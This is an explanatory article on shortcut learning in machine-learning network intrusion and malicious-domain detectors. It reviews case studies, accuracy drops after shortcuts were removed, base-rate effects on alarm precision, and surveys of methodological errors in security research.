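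Both papers concern neural networks in general, and an intrusion detector's features may be easier to inspect than a blur in a photograph. A researcher who sees a column labelled "start time" at least knows what to suspect. But a shortcut can be spread over many columns, such as the packet sizes and the gaps between packets that one attack tool produces. Each of these looks like a legitimate sign of an attack, so an expert reading a list of them would have no reason to test them. Drichel and colleagues attacked the repaired domain classifier and found that hyphens defeated it. The attack didn't depend on an explanation or on someone first suspecting hyphens.

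## What the cases share and what a reported accuracy means

Most of the detectors in these cases had nearly perfect scores on held-out data. Researchers then changed or removed the feature they suspected, or collected data in which it no longer predicted the label:

| Detector | Shortcut | How researchers found it | How they tested it | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detector | Start time and source port | SHAP and a small decision tree | Retrained without both | Balanced accuracy 86.4% → 74.4% |
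| VPN detector | Bytes that depend on the recording | Surrogate tree | Altered the first 128 bytes | F1 0.955 → 0.398 |
| ET-BERT (websites) | Sequence numbers and timestamps | Knowledge of TCP | Randomised them in the test set | Accuracy 97.4% → 19.5% |
| Heartbleed detector | Probably the timing of connections left open | Surrogate tree and captures | Recorded attacks that closed each connection early | F1 1.000 → 0.000 |
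| nPrintML | Time-to-live and other header bits | Surrogate tree | Ran it on a campus network | F1 0.999 → 0.282 |
| Kitsune | Packet volume | Surrogate tree | Slowed the attack down | Anomaly scores fell into the benign range |
| IoT detector (LightGBM) | Recording time | Comparison of feature groups | Retrained without timestamps | Macro-F1 99.28% → 92.58% |
| Domain classifier | "www." prefix | Heatmaps | Added it to names the classifier had caught | Share caught 100% → 26% |
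| Domain classifier | Prefix, dots and top-level domain | Heatmaps | Retrained on the e2LD only | Accuracy 96.9% → 89.1% |
| e2LD classifier | Hyphens | Attack using the network's gradients | Replaced half the characters with hyphens | 99.9% of malicious names missed |

The sizes of these drops aren't comparable, because researchers retrained only some of the detectors. nPrintML's drop also includes the effects of new attack tools and imperfect labels.

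### Where the shortcuts came from

Sorting the shortcuts by origin shows which stage of the work to check. It also helps to know whether an attacker could exploit them:

| Origin | Shortcut | Can an attacker change it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Staging of the attacks | Time-to-live value | Yes, with one setting |
| | Heartbleed connections left open | Yes, by closing them |
| | Packet volume | Only by slowing the attack |
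| | Recording time | No need, because every new date differs |
| Data processing | Missing Ethernet headers in VPN traffic | No, this depends on who prepares the data |
| | Port scans with only one packet | Yes, by sending another packet |
| Choice of benign data | "www.", dots, top-level domain, hyphens | Yes, by editing the algorithm |
| | Invalid domain names | No, because malware needs valid names |
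| Splitting | Sequence numbers shared by training and test packets | No need, because every new flow has new numbers |

The choice of benign data causes the same problem outside network traffic. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and trained a malware detector called Drebin on them. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When they retrained it with malicious apps that also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs the detector used to classify an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

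Data processing can also make a test easier without adding a shortcut. *How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026), an audit of 13 public datasets of encrypted traffic, looked at filters that keep only some of a website's or app's flows. When the researchers tested classifiers on all the flows they could attribute to the website or app, balanced accuracy fell by 13 to 43 percentage points.

A shortcut that no attacker can exploit may still make a detector useless, but it usually does so immediately. A model that has learned the dates of a recording fails on its first day of use, and the operator can see that something is wrong. Relying on the top-level domain is more dangerous because the detector can work well for years, on several networks, until a malware author switches to another.

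### When a predictive feature is a shortcut

Some features are shortcuts by definition, such as the year in which someone recorded an attack, because no attack depends on it. Top-level domains and ports are harder to classify because they are real evidence about today's malware. Mirai's domain-generation algorithm uses .online, .support and .tech, and people who guess FTP passwords connect to port 21. Arp and colleagues accept that relying on unrelated artefacts "can be unproblematic in some cases".

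One way to decide whether a feature is a shortcut is to ask what an attacker would have to give up to change it. Changing a time-to-live value requires giving up nothing. Switching to a new top-level domain means editing the algorithm and perhaps paying a higher registration fee. Scanning more slowly takes time, which only some attackers will accept. The more an attacker must give up, the safer it is to rely on the feature, so a feature that is a shortcut against a determined attacker can still be a useful sign of a careless one.

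Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the rule that uses it. A server's owner decides which port its FTP service uses, and both password guessers and ordinary users have to connect to that port. A detector that flags everything sent to port 21 has therefore learned a shortcut, whereas one that looks for repeated failed logins on port 21 is using the port sensibly. When malware contacts a server that the malware's operator runs, the operator can choose any port, so the port is much weaker evidence.

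There is a good case for keeping features that attackers can change. Attackers must learn that a detector depends on a feature before they can exploit that dependence, and malware already on a machine keeps producing the old domain names until someone updates it. Signatures have the same weakness, yet Campos notes that signature-based systems such as Snort and Suricata remain common. Dropping the features can also reduce detection. Without top-level domains and subdomains, Drichel and Meyer's classifier missed every domain name from two malware families.

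The case for dropping them is that they can override other evidence. When Drichel and Meyer added "www." to malicious names, the random-looking letters were still there, but the prefix outweighed them in 74% of the names, even though it is easy to add and is no evidence that a name is benign.

A model may also ignore good evidence because a shortcut is easier to learn. Arp and colleagues found an example in software that identifies programmers by their style. The training data came from a programming contest in which people pasted in personal templates, including code they never used. Removing the unused code from the test programs lowered the accuracy of two methods by 48%. After retraining without the unused code, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original, because the remaining code contained enough evidence of style.

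A layered defence can get most of the benefit of a changeable feature if that feature can raise an alarm but never cancel one. Drichel and Meyer's two parallel classifiers work this way, provided the operator acts on an alarm from either. A single model that uses all the features doesn't prevent the changeable one from cancelling an alarm. The layered system does, however, raise more false alarms.

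*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, proposes replacing a revealing value with a general one as a compromise. For example, a detector would learn whether an IP address is local or global, but not the address itself, which prevents it from memorising one attacker's machine. In CIC-IDS-2017, however, the benign hosts were inside the network and the attackers were outside, so "local or global" would reveal the label almost as well as the full address. The survey does advise researchers to check for spurious correlations after such a change.

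### How many alarms are correct

Even a detector without shortcuts can have a misleading accuracy, because most test sets contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic. An analyst who receives an alarm wants to know the chance that it is correct, which is the precision. It depends on the TPR, the FPR and the base rate p, the share of all samples that are malicious:

precision = (TPR × p) / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

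The top of the fraction is the share of all samples that are malicious and flagged, and the bottom adds the share that are benign and flagged. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula, Bayes' theorem, to intrusion detection. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore p. The paper illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones.

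Drichel and Meyer's field test at the company provides realistic numbers for domain names. With all the malicious names included, the base rate was 0.36%, or 3,600 malicious names in a million. At a TPR of 85.7% and an FPR of 0.51%, the e2LD classifier would catch 3,085 of them and wrongly flag 5,082 benign names, for a precision of about 38%. A stricter threshold, with a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 0.1%, would catch 2,412 and wrongly flag 996, for a precision of about 71%. The stricter threshold would therefore lose about a fifth of the detections and remove about four-fifths of the false alarms.

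| Malicious share | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 85.7% | 0.51% | 38% |
| 0.36% | 67% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 0.0036% | 85.7% | 0.51% | 0.6% |
| 0.0036% | 67% | 0.1% | 2.4% |

The first two rows are optimistic because they count every name that 46 malware families generated in a month. The last two rows use the share that results when Drichel and Meyer include only 1% of those names. The calculation is also approximate because 85.7% is an average that weights every family equally, although some generate far more names than others.

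Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, and the example supports this. At a base rate of 0.36%, raising the TPR from 85.7% to 100% would increase precision from 38% to only 41%. Halving the FPR would increase precision to 55%.

Accuracy is almost useless here because a program that labeled every domain name benign would be 99.64% accurate. The e2LD classifier would be 99.44% accurate at the first threshold and 99.78% at the stricter one.

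The formula also gives an upper limit on the layered system's precision. If the two classifiers together flag between 0.51% and 0.98% of benign names, precision can't exceed 41% at the low end of that range or 27% at the high end, even if they catch every malicious name. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the operator uses the alarms, since counting them per machine can filter out many of the false ones.

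Rare attacks and shortcuts are separate problems. A lower base rate reduces precision but doesn't change the TPR or FPR. A shortcut makes the published TPR and FPR unreliable, so the precision calculated from them will be wrong.

### How common the errors are

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that apply machine learning to security, all from the field's four leading conferences over a decade. Two reviewers read each paper and discussed it with a third. They looked for ten errors and gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt:

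| Error | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Data that don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Training with information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Testing only in a laboratory | 47% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | 20% |
| Missing or weak baselines | 20% |
| Ignoring attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | 10% |
| Tuning the model on the test set | 10% |
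| Ignoring the base rate | 10% |

The table counts only papers in which the error was fully present. With partial cases included, unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers and training with unavailable information affected 73%. Every paper had at least three errors, and the papers discussed only 22% of these errors.

The reviewers also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. Forty-nine replied, and all agreed that their paper might contain at least one of the errors. On average they counted 2.77 in their own work.

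The 20% figure for spurious correlations is probably too low. The reviewers worked from the papers and their accompanying material, and they often couldn't tell whether a model relied on such a correlation if nobody had tried to explain its decisions. A table of the domain classifier's scores would not have shown any of its shortcuts.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a later review of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that use large language models for security or study the security of the models themselves. It reports spurious correlations in 22 of the papers (31%), but 17 of those were only likely cases. The problem was fully present in four papers and partly present in one. Test data had leaked into training, or probably had, in 65% of the papers. All 72 papers had at least one of the nine errors on the review's list, and their authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases.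 The two reviews used different lists and covered different kinds of research, so comparing them can't show whether the field is getting better or worse.

The group that built Trustee has examined more network models since its 2022 study. In the January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported on eight papers with nine trained models, all with F1 scores close to 1. Besides the VPN detector, the Heartbleed detector, Kitsune, ET-BERT and YaTC, these included nPrintML models for recognising attacks and operating systems, a classifier of IoT devices and a system that picks the quality of streamed video. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it decides and when it will fail, and they judged none of the nine credible. They traced every fault to how the training data was collected,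 generated, represented or used.

The nine-out-of-nine result can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because Willinger and colleagues describe their search as informal and could examine only models whose results they could reproduce. Such models are a small minority. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites a check of nearly 750 AI security papers that took more than eight person-years. The evaluators could run 46% of the code and data packages that authors had provided, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested gave the published results.

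This selection could bias the count in either direction. Researchers who publish working code may be more careful than others, so shortcuts could be more common elsewhere. But the group also looked for scores close to 1, which are a warning sign. It left out most models trained on CIC-IDS-2017 because they would only have added more bad examples.

The verdict on Kitsune is also harsher than the 2022 evidence supports. Jacobs and colleagues limited their findings that year to the Mirai attack, and Kitsune later did well on another IoT dataset. Kitsune fails a definition of credibility that requires good performance across new settings, but it may still be useful in some of them.

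### Which tests would have caught the shortcuts

Researchers can get a more realistic score than a random split gives by testing on later data, on another network or on attacks they left out of training. The cases provide some evidence about each of these tests.

Testing on later data is meant to prevent a model from learning about the future. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets from industrial control systems, warns that information can still leak across the dividing date if a time window overlaps it, if researchers rescale all the data together, or if they choose the alarm threshold using the test data. A later test also can't expose a shortcut that still works, which is why the original domain classifier did well on names from 17 months later.

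A test on another network is stricter, as nPrintML's failure on campus showed. Campos trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, which comes from the same institute and uses largely the same attack tools. The best F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic was 0.776. When the detectors were trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the best F1 was 0.459. One model trained on the 2017 data was right about 99.6% of the flows it flagged but missed more than three-quarters of the attacks.

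Holding out whole attack campaigns predicted these results much better than a random split did. With held-out campaigns, the best F1 was 0.767 within the 2018 dataset and 0.596 within the 2017 dataset, where a random split had given about 0.997. Researchers without access to a second network can therefore get a rough warning from their own data, if each attack type occurs in more than one campaign.

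An average score can hide poor performance on less common classes. When Campos's detectors had to identify the type of attack, one trained on the 2018 data reached an F1 of 0.813 on the 2017 data, but its balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was 28.6%. The F1 was much higher because benign flows make up most of the dataset and dominated the score.

Testing on malware families left out of training has the same weakness. The original domain classifier had a high average on unknown families, which hid its dependence on the top-level domain until Drichel and Meyer left out Mirai and looked at each of Mirai's three top-level domains separately.

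The domain classifier passed all three kinds of test, but four extra characters then defeated it. None of the tests had changed the feature that those characters altered. When an attacker controls a feature, researchers have to test the classifier by changing that feature themselves, even if the classifier performs well on someone else's network.

### Collecting new data after each explanation

These tests can reveal a shortcut but don't remove it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cycle in which researchers train a model, explain it, work out why the data contain a shortcut and then collect new data without it. The netUnicorn platform makes this easier because researchers can describe an experiment in a short program and run it on many machines at once. Several of the platform's creators had also worked on Trustee.

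The experiment covered password guessing against a web service. The training traffic came from a campus network with more than 40 small computers, and the test traffic came from machines at three cloud providers. The four models, trained on 84 flow statistics, were two kinds of tree ensemble, a plain neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for data in tables.

On the first dataset, all four models had an F1 of 1.0 on campus and between 0.56 and 0.66 in the cloud. Surrogate trees showed that the models relied almost entirely on the time-to-live value. Nearly all the benign computers on campus had the same value, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack and raised false alarms in the cloud. SHAP and LIME also ranked this feature first in all 100 flows the researchers checked.

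For the second dataset, Beltiukov and colleagues used a wider variety of machines. The models then relied on the size of the server's initial TCP window, which limits how much data the other side may send at once. For the third dataset, they made the attack tool open a new connection for every guess, which slowed it down, and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. The surrogate trees then used packet sizes and their variation, which plausibly differ between repeated guesses and normal use. The first revision took about 10 lines of code and the second about 20.

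They compared this with cheaper fixes. These are F1 scores in the cloud:

| Training data | Neural network | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| More data collected in the original way | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Second dataset | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second dataset, noise added to the suspected feature | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
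| Second dataset, suspected feature dropped | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Second dataset, artificial samples added | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Third dataset | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Only the third dataset worked for every model, but campus scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.97 with it. A researcher choosing by campus score would therefore have kept the first dataset.

The comparison is less one-sided than Beltiukov and colleagues suggest when they write that the alternatives performed poorly throughout. Dropping the suspected feature brought the two neural networks close to their final scores, but it did not improve the tree ensembles, which presumably relied on another shortcut. The first round of new data was also no better than collecting more of the old kind. Most of the gain came from the second round, which changed the attack and the benign traffic together, so it isn't clear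 which change helped.

The researchers also used the cloud results when deciding that the TCP window was a shortcut, so the cloud was no longer an entirely independent test. A fourth network that they had never looked at would have been better evidence.

The success was narrow. When Beltiukov and colleagues replaced the password-guessing tool with another that had the same goal, on the same network, F1 fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Retraining the models on attacks from both tools raised F1 to about 0.93. Collecting new data can remove the shortcuts that researchers find, but attackers can keep changing tools, so researchers would have to keep collecting data. Beltiukov and colleagues don't claim that the final models are free of shortcuts.

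### What authors would have to show

In their 2025 editorial, Willinger and colleagues argue that training a model and reporting its score on held-out data is no longer a scientific contribution, since software can now do it automatically. They want authors to explain why a model works, how it decides and when it fails, and reviewers to reject papers that don't rule out shortcuts, weakness on unfamiliar data and lucky guesses. They anticipate the objection that this asks too much, and reply that the extra work would help reduce the number of weak papers, which reviewers can't keep up with.

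Nobody could meet the demand if it were taken literally. The same group wrote in 2022 that proving an arbitrary black-box model free of such faults is an unsolved problem. Reviewers could instead require specific tests, such as comparing the detector with a simple baseline, running it on data from another network, and altering each of the features that an explanation ranks highest. A detector that passed these tests could still rely on a shortcut, but most of the detectors in these cases would have failed at least one.

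The demand also needn't apply to every task. In their 2023 manifesto, Willinger and colleagues accepted that for low-stakes tasks such as spam filtering, people can tolerate a few wrong decisions and don't need to know how a model works. They considered network security high-stakes because a wrong decision can cost revenue or shut down services that a business depends on.
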